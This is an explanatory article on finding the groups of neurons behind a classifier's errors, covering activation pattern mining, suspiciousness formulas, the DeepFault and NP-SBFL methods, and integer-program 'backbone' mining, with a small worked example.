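# Finding the groups of neurons behind a neural network's errors by mining activation patterns

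## Background: network errors, active neurons and pattern mining

An error sub-network is a group of units in a neural network that is active together on many of the inputs the network gets wrong, and that researchers propose as a source of those errors. To look for one, they record which units are active on each input and search for combinations that appear on errors but rarely on other inputs. Most of the direct work has been on small image and sound classifiers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the same question in language models, often using learned features as the units in place of neurons.

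### Layers, neurons and mistakes

A neuron in a neural network is a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer after the first takes the previous layer's activations as input. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The last layer gives the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time, over many examples, until the answers are mostly right.

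A classifier's last layer outputs one score for each possible label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. If that label is wrong, the network has misclassified the input, which is then called a failing input. An input that the network classifies correctly is called a passing input.

Whether a neuron counts as active depends on a cut-off the researcher picks. With ReLU, zero is a natural cut-off, but it may leave most of a layer active. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Identification and Uses of Deep Learning Backbones via Pattern Mining*, instead rank neurons by influence, defined as the size of the activation times the summed size of the neuron's weights, and count only a fixed number of the most influential ones as active. Changing the cut-off changes which neurons count as active for the same photograph, so every result about active neurons depends partly on this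 choice.

An error can depend on several neurons because the network adds their contributions. Suppose the network is shown a photograph of a dog and gives the label "dog" a score of 1.0, while two neurons in the last hidden layer can each add 0.6 to the score for "cat". If only one of them is active, "cat" scores 0.6 and the network answers correctly, but if both are active, "cat" scores 1.2 and the network answers wrongly. Neither neuron is faulty by itself, and both would help the network label a photograph of a cat correctly.

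Across layers, the dependence is on the source of a neuron's activity. Several earlier neurons feed into a neuron in a later layer, and its activity may be harmless when one of them causes it but accompany errors when another does.

### What a picture of one neuron shows

The best-known way to find out what a neuron responds to is feature visualisation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from an image of random noise and use derivatives to alter it step by step so that a chosen neuron's activation rises. The resulting picture shows what drives that neuron, such as curves, dog fur or balls. They argue that this has an advantage over searching a dataset for images that activate the neuron, because it separates what causes the activation from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause.

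Some neurons respond to more than one kind of subject. One that they examined responded to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars. They took such cases as a sign that the single neuron may be the wrong unit for understanding a network, and pointed out that neurons represent images in combination. They also tried optimising an image for two neurons at once, but said this was only a beginning, since hundreds of directions interact in a real network and they had almost no idea how to select the meaningful ones.

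That difficulty of selection matters for errors because feature visualisation can illustrate a combination of neurons that someone has already chosen, but cannot find one. The picture shows an input that would strongly activate the neuron, but not which real inputs activate it, which other neurons are active on those inputs, or whether the network answers them correctly.

One debugging method, described in *NeuroInspect* (2023), does start from the mistakes. It takes a set of misclassified samples, finds the five neurons that contribute most to each mistake, calculates how often each neuron appears on these lists, and visualises the most frequent ones. It ranks neurons individually, and only those in the layer just before the output. Two neurons that each appear on half the lists would have the same individual rates whether they always appeared together or never did.

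Feature visualisations can also be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a six-unit circuit into an image classifier. One unit distinguishes natural photographs from the synthetic images that feature visualisation produces, with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit then routes the two kinds of input differently, so that a unit that responds to feathers in photographs yields a visualisation of a donut. Falsifying every visualisation in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This manipulation was deliberate, but they also found that in unaltered networks, visualisations activate largely different paths from natural images.

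The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports an earlier finding that people learn no more about a network's behaviour from these visualisations than from looking at data samples. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) notes that current methods often produce unrecognisable images and offers a version meant to give clearer ones. Even with clearer images, the user would still have to choose which neurons to visualise.

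### Inputs as rows, neurons as columns

Pattern mining instead relies on counting. It grew out of retail, where bar codes let shops store the contents of every basket and analysts wanted to know which products customers bought together. Livanos and Davidson apply the idea to neural networks by treating each input as a basket and each neuron it activates as a product in that basket. This gives a table with one row per input, one column per neuron, and a 1 wherever the input activates the neuron.

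We will use a small invented example throughout. A network has two hidden layers, with neurons a1, a2 and a3 in layer 1 and b1 and b2 in layer 2. Given ten photographs of dogs, it labels four of them "cat" (F1 to F4) and labels the other six correctly (P1 to P6).

| Input | Answer | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F2 | wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
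| F3 | wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F4 | wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P1 | right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P2 | right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P3 | right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P4 | right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P5 | right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P6 | right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The support of a group of neurons is the fraction of inputs in a set that activate every neuron in the group. If N(k) is the set of neurons that input k activates, the support of a group G on a set of inputs D is the number of inputs k in D with G ⊆ N(k), divided by the size of D. A group is a frequent pattern if its support is above a threshold the researcher sets. It is a discriminative pattern if its support is much higher on failing inputs than on passing ones.

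| Group | Support on failing inputs | Support on passing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| {b1} | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| {a1} | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| {b2} | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| {a1, b1} | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| {a1, b2} | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| {a1, b1, b2} | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| {a1, a3, b1, b2} | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

Neuron b1 has the maximum possible frequency on the failing inputs, but it is no use because it is active on every input. Neurons a1 and b2 are each active on all four failing inputs but also on half the passing inputs, so neither alone separates wrong answers from right ones. The pair does, because no passing input activates both. A suspiciousness score rates one neuron at a time by how its activity differs between failing and passing inputs. It would give a1 and b2 the same middling score and would not show that they are never active together on a passing input.

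The intersection and union of the failing rows both tend to be poor summaries on real data. The intersection keeps only neurons active on every failing input. This happens to work in the example, but a single odd input can remove a neuron. The union keeps any neuron active on at least one failing input, so it soon includes nearly every neuron. Livanos and Davidson illustrate this with five inputs and eight neurons. Four of the neurons are each active on 80% of the inputs, and the other four on 20%. The intersection is empty and the union is the whole network, although the four common neurons are clearly the summary we want.

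### Why the search needs a pruning rule

Testing every possible group is infeasible. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups that contain at least one neuron, or 31 for the five neurons of the example. One of the networks that Livanos and Davidson study, a birdsong detector, has two fully connected layers of 256 and 32 neurons, which gives about 5 × 10⁸⁶ groups. Even a search limited to groups of at most three neurons would cover almost four million.

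Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, made searches of this kind practical by observing that a group cannot be more frequent than any of its parts, since every input that activates the whole group also activates each part. If a pair falls below the minimum support, so does every larger group that contains it, and the search can skip those groups without counting them. This is the Apriori rule, which gives their algorithm, Apriori, its name.

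The algorithm finds frequent groups in order of size, starting with the smallest. It counts single items, keeps the frequent ones, joins them into candidate pairs, counts those, and repeats the process for larger groups. Before counting a candidate, it checks that every smaller group inside it is frequent. In Agrawal and Srikant's example, the frequent trios are {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {2,3,4}. Joining trios that share their first two items gives two candidates of size four, {1,2,3,4} and {1,3,4,5}. The algorithm discards {1,3,4,5} without counting it because {1,4,5} is not frequent.

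On the four failing inputs, with a minimum support of 100%, the rule reduces the number of counts from 31 to nine. The first pass counts the five neurons and drops a2 and a3. The second pass counts three pairs instead of ten, and the third counts one trio instead of ten. No larger groups remain to count.

Borgelt (2012), in *Frequent item set mining*, describes Apriori as mainly of historical interest, because algorithms that explore one branch of the search at a time are faster and need less memory. The later algorithms still use Apriori's pruning rule. Borgelt also notes that neurobiologists came very close to frequent pattern mining in 1978, some 15 years before Apriori.

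Two difficulties remain after pruning. The first is that every subset of a frequent group is also frequent, so the output fills up with these subsets. Thirty neurons active on every failing input would yield more than a billion frequent patterns, all conveying the same information. The usual remedy is to report only closed patterns, which are those whose support drops when any other neuron is added. If the minimum support in the example is lowered to three of the four failing inputs, there are 15 frequent patterns but only two closed ones, {a1, b1, b2} and {a1, a3, b1, b2}.

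The other difficulty is that the Apriori rule holds for support but not for the gap between two supports, which is what makes a pattern discriminative. Neurons a1 and b2 each have a gap of 50 percentage points between failing and passing inputs, but the pair has a gap of 100. Adding a neuron can widen the gap because support may fall faster on the passing inputs than on the failing ones. A search that discarded a1 and b2 for their modest individual gaps would never reach the pair. It is still safe to prune by support on the failing inputs alone. The gap can never exceed that support, so if a group is rare among failures, the search can discard it and every larger group that contains it.

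### Connected groups

A table of ones and zeros doesn't record how the neurons are connected. Two neurons may be active together even if neither passes a signal to the other, and a set of scattered neurons is hard to interpret as a mechanism. Livanos and Davidson therefore treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and non-zero weights as edges. They require each group to form a connected subgraph, meaning that a path within the group links every pair of its neurons. They also require at least one neuron from every hidden layer, and call a group that meets both requirements a backbone.

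In the example, {a1, b2} qualifies if the weight between the two neurons is not zero. The pair {b1, b2} does not qualify, because neurons in the same layer of such a network are not directly connected.

The connectivity requirement excludes more groups in some architectures than in others. If every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer and no weight is exactly zero, any group with members in two neighbouring layers is connected. The requirement then rules out little besides groups that skip a layer and groups of several neurons within one layer. A link with a tiny weight also counts as much as one with a large weight.

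Mining subgraphs is generally much harder than mining baskets, because an algorithm has to recognise the same shape wherever it recurs, and that matching problem is computationally intractable in the worst case. In a neural network, each neuron has a fixed identity, so an algorithm can avoid this problem and find a group in an input's record by looking up the group's columns.

### The precedent in software debugging

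Software engineers used this approach on ordinary programs well before anyone tried it on neural networks. A program's functions call one another as it runs, and a call graph is a record of which functions called which during one run. Some bugs do not crash the program and only give a wrong result on certain inputs, so the programmer has no error message to start from. The programmer does have a collection of runs, some with correct results and some with incorrect ones.

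In 2005, Liu, Yan and colleagues were the first to apply graph mining to such records, in *Mining Behavior Graphs for “Backtrace” of Noncrashing Bugs*. They mined frequent subgraphs, described each run by the subgraphs it contained, and trained a classifier to tell correct runs from incorrect ones. They treated a function as suspicious if adding graphs that included it made the classifier markedly more precise.

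In *Mining Edge-Weighted Call Graphs to Localise Software Bugs*, Eichinger, Böhm and Huber added how often each call happened. They tested the method on 14 faulty versions of a small Java program with 25 functions, running each version 100 times. Their ranking put a faulty function among the top three in 13 versions and eighth in the other. Eichinger, Oßner and Böhm later studied real defects in Mozilla Rhino, a project of about 49,000 lines, in *Scalable Software-Defect Localisation by Hierarchical Mining of Dynamic Call Graphs*. They reduced the code a developer had to inspect to around 6% of the project. They also mention that one function calling another may lead to a failure only if a third function is called as well, which is a reason to mine groups.

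Henderson (2017) makes the same argument in the dissertation *Frequent Subgraph Analysis and Its Software Engineering Applications*, objecting that statistics on single program elements are "blind to the relationships between the elements". Henderson also ran into the explosion of candidates, as graphs of the code of moderately sized Java programs, around 70,000 lines each, contained more than a hundred million subgraphs that recurred at least five times. Listing them all was impractical, so Henderson's fault-finding method randomly samples subgraphs, favouring those associated with failure.

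In the test on the small Java program, the researchers had planted the bugs themselves, so they could check the ranking against a known answer. The parallel with trained networks is limited because a network usually has no such answer to check against. No one wrote a faulty line, and the same training procedure produced every weight, including those involved in the errors.

### Accompanying, predicting and causing errors

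Eichinger, Böhm and Huber describe a problem that also applies to neural networks. Suppose a bug makes function *a* call function *d* twenty times instead of twice. Each call to *d* triggers calls to *e* and *f*, so those also increase tenfold. Although nothing is wrong with the calls from *d* to *e* and *f*, they distinguish bad runs from good ones exactly as well as the call from *a* to *d*. The researchers name these patterns follow-up bugs, and remove a call from the ranking when its score equals that of the call leading to it.

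Three claims are easy to confuse and therefore need to be kept separate. The first is that a group accompanies errors, which means that, in the inputs examined, its support is higher on failing inputs than on passing ones. The table alone is enough to establish that the pair {a1, b2} accompanies the example's errors perfectly.

The claim that the group predicts errors is about inputs that were not used in the search. It must be tested on fresh data, because a search through many groups will find some that match the errors by luck. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten inputs, so a pair of neurons that is unrelated to the errors but active together on exactly four inputs has a 1 in 210 chance of matching the four failures. The 288 neurons in the birdsong network's fully connected layers form 41,328 pairs. If every pair were like this, about 197 would match the errors perfectly by chance.

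A group of neurons can pass that test without causing the errors. Blur in a photograph might activate a1 and b2 and also, by a separate route, push the answer towards "cat". The pair would then be a reliable warning sign, useful for flagging doubtful answers, but changing those neurons would not fix the errors.

Showing that the group causes errors requires changing its neurons' activations. The standard method is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the calculation. In the example, an experimenter could set a1 to zero on F1 to F4 and see whether the wrong answers become right, then force a1 on for P4 to P6, where b2 is already active, and see whether the right answers become wrong. The results would need careful interpretation because a1 feeds b2, so silencing a1 may also silence b2. Neuron a1 is also active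 on P1 to P3, which the network gets right but might get wrong without it.

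## Scoring neurons and paths by their activity on failed inputs

The simplest way to look for the neurons behind a network's errors is to score each neuron separately. The method comes from spectrum-based fault localisation, a technique for debugging ordinary programs. A programmer runs a set of tests, records which statements each test executes, and inspects the statements that failing tests execute often and passing tests execute rarely. In a neural network, neurons take the place of statements, and a neuron counts as executed when it is active.

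### Four counts and three formulas

The method keeps four counts for each neuron over a set of test inputs:

- AF: failing inputs on which the neuron is active
- IF: failing inputs on which it is inactive
- AP: passing inputs on which it is active
- IP: passing inputs on which it is inactive

A suspiciousness score turns these counts into a single number. Three common formulas, with F = AF + IF for all failing inputs and P = AP + IP for all passing ones, are:

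- Tarantula = (AF/F) / (AF/F + AP/P)
- Ochiai = AF / √(F × (AF + AP))
- Barinel = 1 − AP / (AF + AP)

Tarantula compares how often a neuron is active on failing inputs with how often it is active on passing ones, and gives 0.5 when the two rates are equal. Barinel is the proportion of failing inputs among those that activate the neuron. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the Barinel score and the proportion of failing inputs that activate the neuron, so it lowers the score of a neuron that is inactive on some failures.

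The table below shows the scores for the example network, based on its four failing and six passing photographs of dogs. In the last row, the pair counts as active when both neurons are active.

| | AF | IF | AP | IP | Tarantula | Ochiai | Barinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| a2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
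| b1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| b2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| {a1, b2} | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas differ in which neuron they rank as most suspicious. Tarantula and Barinel rank a3 first because it is active on only one passing input. Ochiai ranks a1 and b2 just ahead of a3 because a3 is inactive on one of the failures. All three formulas give the pair {a1, b2} a perfect score, but a researcher who followed Tarantula's ranking of single neurons would study a3 and miss the pair.

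Tarantula and Barinel give the same order here because, once F and P are fixed, both scores depend only on the ratio of AP to AF and fall as that ratio rises. Their scores can differ, but they always rank neurons the same way if every neuron's counts come from the same failing and passing inputs.

### DeepFault

As far as they knew, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) were the first to apply these scores to neural networks, in *DeepFault*. They studied three networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and three that sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as dogs, birds and cars. The digit networks had five to eight hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons and were at least 95% accurate. The photograph networks were 70% to 76% accurate.

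DeepFault runs the test images through a network one class at a time and counts a hidden neuron as active when its output exceeds a preset threshold. It then scores the hidden neurons and selects the k most suspicious, breaking ties in favor of those closer to the output. Eniser and colleagues scored neurons with three formulas: Tarantula, Ochiai and D*, computed as AF³ / (AP + IF). They chose k between 1 and 10 for MNIST and between 10 and 50 for CIFAR-10.

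DeepFault had no list of truly faulty neurons to compare with this selection, so it tested the selection indirectly. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly and calculates how each suspicious neuron's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then averages these derivatives over the k neurons and shifts every pixel in the direction that raises their average activation, by at most 10% of the full brightness range. Feature visualisation uses the same technique, gradient ascent, but starts from noise. If the neurons matter for errors, the network should misclassify many of the altered images.

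The results with ten neurons show how often the networks still gave the right answer on altered images. For the last column, Eniser and colleagues picked neurons at random, with a similar spread across the layers.

| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST 2 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST 3 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
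| CIFAR-10 1 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 3 | about 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

On MNIST, all three formulas selected neurons that were far more effective at producing errors than random ones. On CIFAR-10, D* did no better than chance, and Ochiai's advantage nearly disappeared on the third network. Eniser and colleagues link D*'s failure to its tendency to select neurons in the early layers of those networks.

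The comparison with random neurons is the most useful part of the experiment, but it becomes less fair as k grows. On the third MNIST network, accuracy after exciting random neurons was 39% for one neuron and 87% for ten. Exciting unrelated neurons probably requires conflicting pixel changes, which cancel out when averaged. Neurons that tend to be active together would conflict less, even if they have nothing to do with errors. A stricter control would use groups of neurons that are active together but have low suspiciousness scores.

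Eniser and colleagues conclude that training has not properly adjusted the weights of the suspicious neurons. But a neuron that works correctly could produce the same results. Suppose a neuron responds correctly to cats. Among photographs of dogs, it would be most active on those the network misclassifies as cats, so it would receive a high suspiciousness score. Exciting it would raise the score for "cat" and produce more errors. Such cases are likely because the method scores neurons separately for each class.

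### From neurons to paths

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) argues that DeepFault ignores how a neuron's effect travels through later layers. Its method, NP-SBFL, selects suspicious neurons in every layer and joins them into a path.

It begins with layer-wise relevance propagation, a way of dividing a network's output among the neurons that produced it. The calculation starts with the score of a class and works backwards. Each neuron's relevance is split among the neurons in the layer before it, in proportion to what each contributed:

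Rⱼ = Σₖ [xⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ] Rₖ

Here xⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to a neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance of k. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. In the earlier example of a dog photograph, two neurons each add 0.6 to the score for "cat", so the score is 1.2 and each neuron has a relevance of 0.6. If one of them gets three quarters of its input from a single neuron in the previous layer, it passes 0.45 of its relevance back to that neuron.

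NP-SBFL next finds the critical neurons in each layer, which are the smallest set whose relevances add up to more than a fraction α of the class score. Hashemifar and colleagues set α to 0.7, which gives a threshold of 0.84 in the example. Neither neuron reaches it alone, so both are critical. This rule removes neurons that are active but contribute little to the answer.

The method then keeps the four counts for the critical neurons, treating any output above zero as active, and calculates each neuron's Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel score within its layer. The k highest-scoring neurons in each layer, taken in order from input to output, form the suspicious path. With k = 10, the path contains ten neurons per layer, and the method does not check how strongly they connect to one another.

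To test the path, Hashemifar and colleagues alter correctly classified images, as in DeepFault. Exciting a neuron in one layer can switch off a neuron in another, so they developed multi-stage gradient ascent, which works through the layers in turn. If aₗ is the summed activation of the suspicious neurons in layer l, the procedure at that layer changes the image to increase

aₗ + Σ (aₘ − |aₗ − aₘ|), summed over layers m = 1 to l.

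The sum rewards activity in the layers already visited, and the subtracted term penalises a gap between those layers and the current one. A simpler version of NP-SBFL uses plain gradient ascent, which excites all the suspicious neurons at once.

### What the detection rate measures

Hashemifar and colleagues tested six networks with the same layer sizes and accuracies as those in DeepFault, using three values of k for each network. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75% for multi-stage NP-SBFL with Tarantula, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai and 60.61% for plain gradient ascent with Ochiai.

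These detection rates appear to be the share of misclassified altered images on which the suspicious path is active. They are not the share of all altered images that the network misclassifies. On the third CIFAR-10 network, DeepFault with Ochiai has a detection rate of 100%, yet the network still classifies over 99% of the altered images correctly. The next table gives both quantities, averaged over the 18 combinations of network and k from the paper's detailed results.

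| Method | Formula | Detection rate | Altered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | Tarantula | 34% | 38% |
| DeepFault | Ochiai | 90% | 28% |
| DeepFault | Barinel | 34% | 38% |
| NP-SBFL, plain ascent | Tarantula | 67% | 39% |
| NP-SBFL, plain ascent | Ochiai | 61% | 41% |
| NP-SBFL, plain ascent | Barinel | 46% | 41% |
| NP-SBFL, multi-stage | Tarantula | 97% | 67% |
| NP-SBFL, multi-stage | Ochiai | 61% | 73% |
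| NP-SBFL, multi-stage | Barinel | 51% | 73% |

The detection rate depends heavily on the formula. With Ochiai, DeepFault's rate is well above multi-stage NP-SBFL's. The new method does better in the last column, where it produces the most errors with every formula.

Part of that advantage may come from changing the images more. On MNIST with Tarantula, NP-SBFL's total change to an image was about twice as large as DeepFault's, and its largest change to a single pixel was 46 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 25. DeepFault also did much worse here than in its original evaluation. With Ochiai and ten neurons, accuracy on altered MNIST images was 68% to 78%, whereas Eniser and colleagues had reported 13% to 23%, which is lower than the 24% to 41% that multi-stage NP-SBFL achieved with the same formula and k. The experiment also didn't include randomly chosen paths for comparison, so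 it can't show how much of the effect comes from the choice of neurons and how much from the strength of the procedure that excites them.

The path was also active on almost every altered image, so its activity did not distinguish errors from correct answers. For multi-stage NP-SBFL with Tarantula, it was active on 96.9% of all altered images and 96.8% of the misclassified ones. Hashemifar and colleagues report correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 between path activity and failure, but these compare how often the path is active on all altered images with how often it is active on the misclassified ones. Both rates rise whenever the path becomes easier to activate.

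A path is very easy to activate when k is large. By the paper's description, an image activates the path if it activates at least one selected neuron in each layer, and k = 10 selects half the neurons in every hidden layer of the third MNIST network. With k = 10, every method had a detection rate above 99.9% on all three MNIST networks.

Tarantula and Barinel gave identical results for DeepFault, as they must when every neuron has the same totals. But in NP-SBFL they selected different neurons, which suggests that the totals varied. The printed pseudocode would make them vary because it adds a correctly classified image to the failing counts of every neuron that is not critical for that image. If the software does the same, a neuron with a high score is not necessarily active on errors.

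Hashemifar and colleagues also applied the multi-stage method, with Tarantula and k = 50, to four other image collections.

| Collection | Subject | Accuracy on altered images | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing | 36% | 73.5% |
| FER2013 | facial expressions | 35% | 99.7% |
| GTSRB | traffic signs | 20% | 99.9% |
| Caltech101 | 101 kinds of object | 43% | 100% |

The procedure can clearly produce errors on varied images, but the paper did not test DeepFault or a random control on these collections. It also notes that gradient ascent needs inputs that can change smoothly, which makes the method hard to apply to text.

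### Natural errors and joint activity

Making a network fail on an altered image does not show why it failed on a natural one. Altering the pixels changes the activity of many neurons besides the selected ones, and any of those could have caused the new error. Even if the selected path did cause it, the original errors might have had a different cause.

A more direct test would be to ablate the path on images the network gets wrong and compare the effect with ablating a random path of the same size. Neither DeepFault nor NP-SBFL includes this test. DeepFault does provide good evidence that, on MNIST, targeting high-scoring neurons produces errors more effectively than targeting random ones.

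Joining neurons with high individual scores also differs from finding neurons that are active together. In the example network, suppose all the neurons are critical and NP-SBFL takes the top-scoring neuron from each layer. Tarantula gives the path a3–b2, which is active on three of the four failures. Ochiai gives the perfect pair, a1–b2, but only because a1 scores slightly higher than a3 (0.756 versus 0.750).

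The scores don't account for whether neurons are active together, as a small change to the table shows. Suppose b2 is active on P1 to P3 instead of P4 to P6. Its four counts don't change, so neither do the scores, and Ochiai still selects a1–b2. But the two neurons are now active together on half of the passing inputs, so the pair no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

Relevance propagation does not solve this problem. It uses the connections between layers to identify the neurons critical for an image, but the four counts are then kept separately for each neuron, so they don't show which neurons were critical together.

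### Faulty settings and badly trained neurons

Researchers also use "fault localisation" to mean finding mistakes in how a network was designed or trained, such as an unsuitable learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights) or too few passes through the training data. Such a mistake can affect every neuron, so a list of suspicious neurons would describe it poorly.

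*An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared four fault localisation tools, but did not include DeepFault. Neuralint checks a network's design against 23 rules without training it. DeepDiagnosis monitors training for symptoms such as weights that stop changing, and UMLAUT combines both kinds of check. DeepFD trains classifiers on measurements from the training runs of correct and deliberately damaged programs to predict which of five settings is wrong.

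The benchmark had 33 faulty networks, 17 with artificial faults and 16 with faults from real bug reports. The researchers checked each tool's output against a ground truth, which was the setting they had changed for an artificial fault and the fix in the bug report for a real one. DeepFD had the highest average recall, finding 33% of the known faults. Its precision was 21%, meaning that about a fifth of the faults it reported matched the ground truth.

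Even this ground truth is incomplete because several changes may repair the same network. Humbatova and colleagues searched for alternatives by changing one setting at a time, training each new version ten times, and keeping those that performed at least as well as the known fix. They limited the search to 48 hours per fault and found alternatives for 22 of the 33 faults. Counting these as correct raised DeepFD's recall to 55% and its precision to 37%.

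*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study that covered 22 of the faults, contains an example. The researchers had put the wrong activation function into one layer of a network that sorts news articles. Neuralint reported a problem with the loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise, and scored zero against the known answer. When the alternative fixes were also accepted as correct, its recall and precision for that fault were both 100%.

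Reliable cases are scarce. Humbatova and colleagues drew some of their real faults from a review of five benchmarks in which only 18 of 490 reported faults were both realistic and consistently reproducible. Nine of their 16 real faults came from the benchmark used to develop DeepFD, which may have favoured that tool. In the same group's follow-up, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4 did 44% better at localisation than the second-best tool.

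There is no comparable way to confirm that a suspicious neuron in an ordinary trained network is at fault. Hashemifar and colleagues acknowledge that a misclassification need not imply a bug, since no trained network is right on every input.

Researchers could test the scores on a known fault by damaging the weights of a few neurons in a trained network and checking whether the scores identify those neurons. However, natural errors may not resemble the planted damage. Neither DeepFault nor NP-SBFL was tested this way.

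## Mining a connected subgraph shared by misclassified inputs

The backbone method of Livanos and Davidson searches for groups of neurons that are active together on errors, which scores for single neurons cannot show. It takes a set of inputs with something in common, which they call a concept, such as all the dogs that a network labelled "cat". It then looks for a backbone, a connected group of neurons, with at least one in every hidden layer, that is active on as many of those inputs as possible. Correctly labelled dogs would form another concept, with its own backbone.

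### Influence and the table of active neurons

For each input, the method counts only the r most influential neurons as active, where

influence = |activation| × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

and w₁, w₂ and so on are the neuron's weights. A neuron with an activation of 2 and weights of 0.5, −1.5 and 1 has an influence of 2 × 3 = 6. A neuron with a higher activation of 5 but weights of only 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 has an influence of 2. The definition doesn't specify whether the weights are incoming or outgoing. Outgoing weights would suit the name better, since they determine how strongly a neuron affects the next layer.

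Because the formula uses absolute values, it ignores the direction of a neuron's effect. When the network labels a dog "cat", a neuron that pushes strongly towards "dog" can be rated as influential as one that pushes towards "cat". The sum of the weights is also the same for every input, so a neuron with large weights tends to rank highly whether or not the network answers correctly.

The result is a table like the one for the example network. With a fixed r, every row would contain the same number of ones. The example uses a simple cut-off instead, so its rows contain between two and four ones, but the algorithms work the same way on both kinds of table.

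Livanos and Davidson do not report their values of r or say whether r applies to each layer separately or to the whole network. This matters because their search relies on every input activating at least one neuron in every layer, and a single ranking of the whole network could leave out a layer whose neurons have small weights.

### The optimisation problem

A good backbone should describe all the inputs in its concept, differ from the backbones of other concepts, and be small. Neither the intersection nor the union of the active sets reliably meets all three criteria. Suppose the example network also labels a fifth dog, F5, as "cat", and F5 activates only a2 and b1. The intersection of the failing rows then shrinks from {a1, b1, b2} to {b1}, which has no neuron in layer 1.

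Livanos and Davidson instead write the task as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Here each unknown is 1 if a neuron belongs to a concept's backbone and 0 if it does not. If R(i) is the backbone of concept i, and N(i, j) is the set of neurons that input j of that concept activates, the program minimises the total size of all the backbones under four constraints:

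- Complete coverage: R(i) ⊆ N(i, j) for every input j, so each input activates the whole backbone.
- Orthogonality: R(i) and R(k) have no neuron in common if i and k are different concepts.
- Layer inclusion: R(i) contains at least one neuron from every hidden layer.
- Connectivity: a path of non-zero weights within R(i) links every pair of its neurons.

Complete coverage requires the backbone to lie inside the intersection of the active sets. In a network with dense layers, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so requiring the backbone to be connected adds almost nothing to requiring a neuron from each layer. The smallest backbone therefore has exactly one neuron per layer, since any more would only add to its size.

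For the original four failing dogs, {a1, b1} and {a1, b2} are both solutions. The program rates them equally, although every passing input activates b1 and no passing input activates a1 and b2 together.

Orthogonality does not resolve the tie. Suppose the six correctly labelled dogs form a second concept. The only neuron they all activate is b1, so they share no neuron in layer 1 and the program has no solution. If the program could ignore P1 to P3, it could use the neurons shared by the other three, which are a2, b1 and b2. It could then return {a1, b2} for the failures and {a2, b1} for the successes, but {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} would have the same total size. Orthogonality prevents two backbones from sharing a neuron, but correctly labelled inputs can still activate neurons in the backbone for the failures.

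### Allowing exceptions

Since the strict program often has no solution, Livanos and Davidson also describe a relaxed one that may leave a limited number of inputs uncovered and let a limited number of neurons appear in more than one backbone. The printed inequalities are hard to reconcile with this description. One takes the neurons that an input activates, removes those in the backbone, and requires the result to be at least as large as the number of inputs the program may ignore. This compares a set of neurons with a count of inputs.

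An earlier program for a similar task is easier to follow. Davidson, Gourru and Ravi (*The Cluster Description Problem*, 2018) looked for short descriptions of groups of Twitter accounts. Each description was a set of hashtags that had to include at least one from every account in the group, and two groups could not share a hashtag. To allow exceptions, they gave each account a variable z, equal to 1 if the program ignored that account, and capped the sum of these variables. A separate limit controlled how many descriptions could use the same hashtag.

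They tried this on 136 hashtags and 1,000 politically active accounts divided into two communities. The strict version had no solution. When they let the program ignore up to five accounts in each community, it found a solution that ignored three in total.

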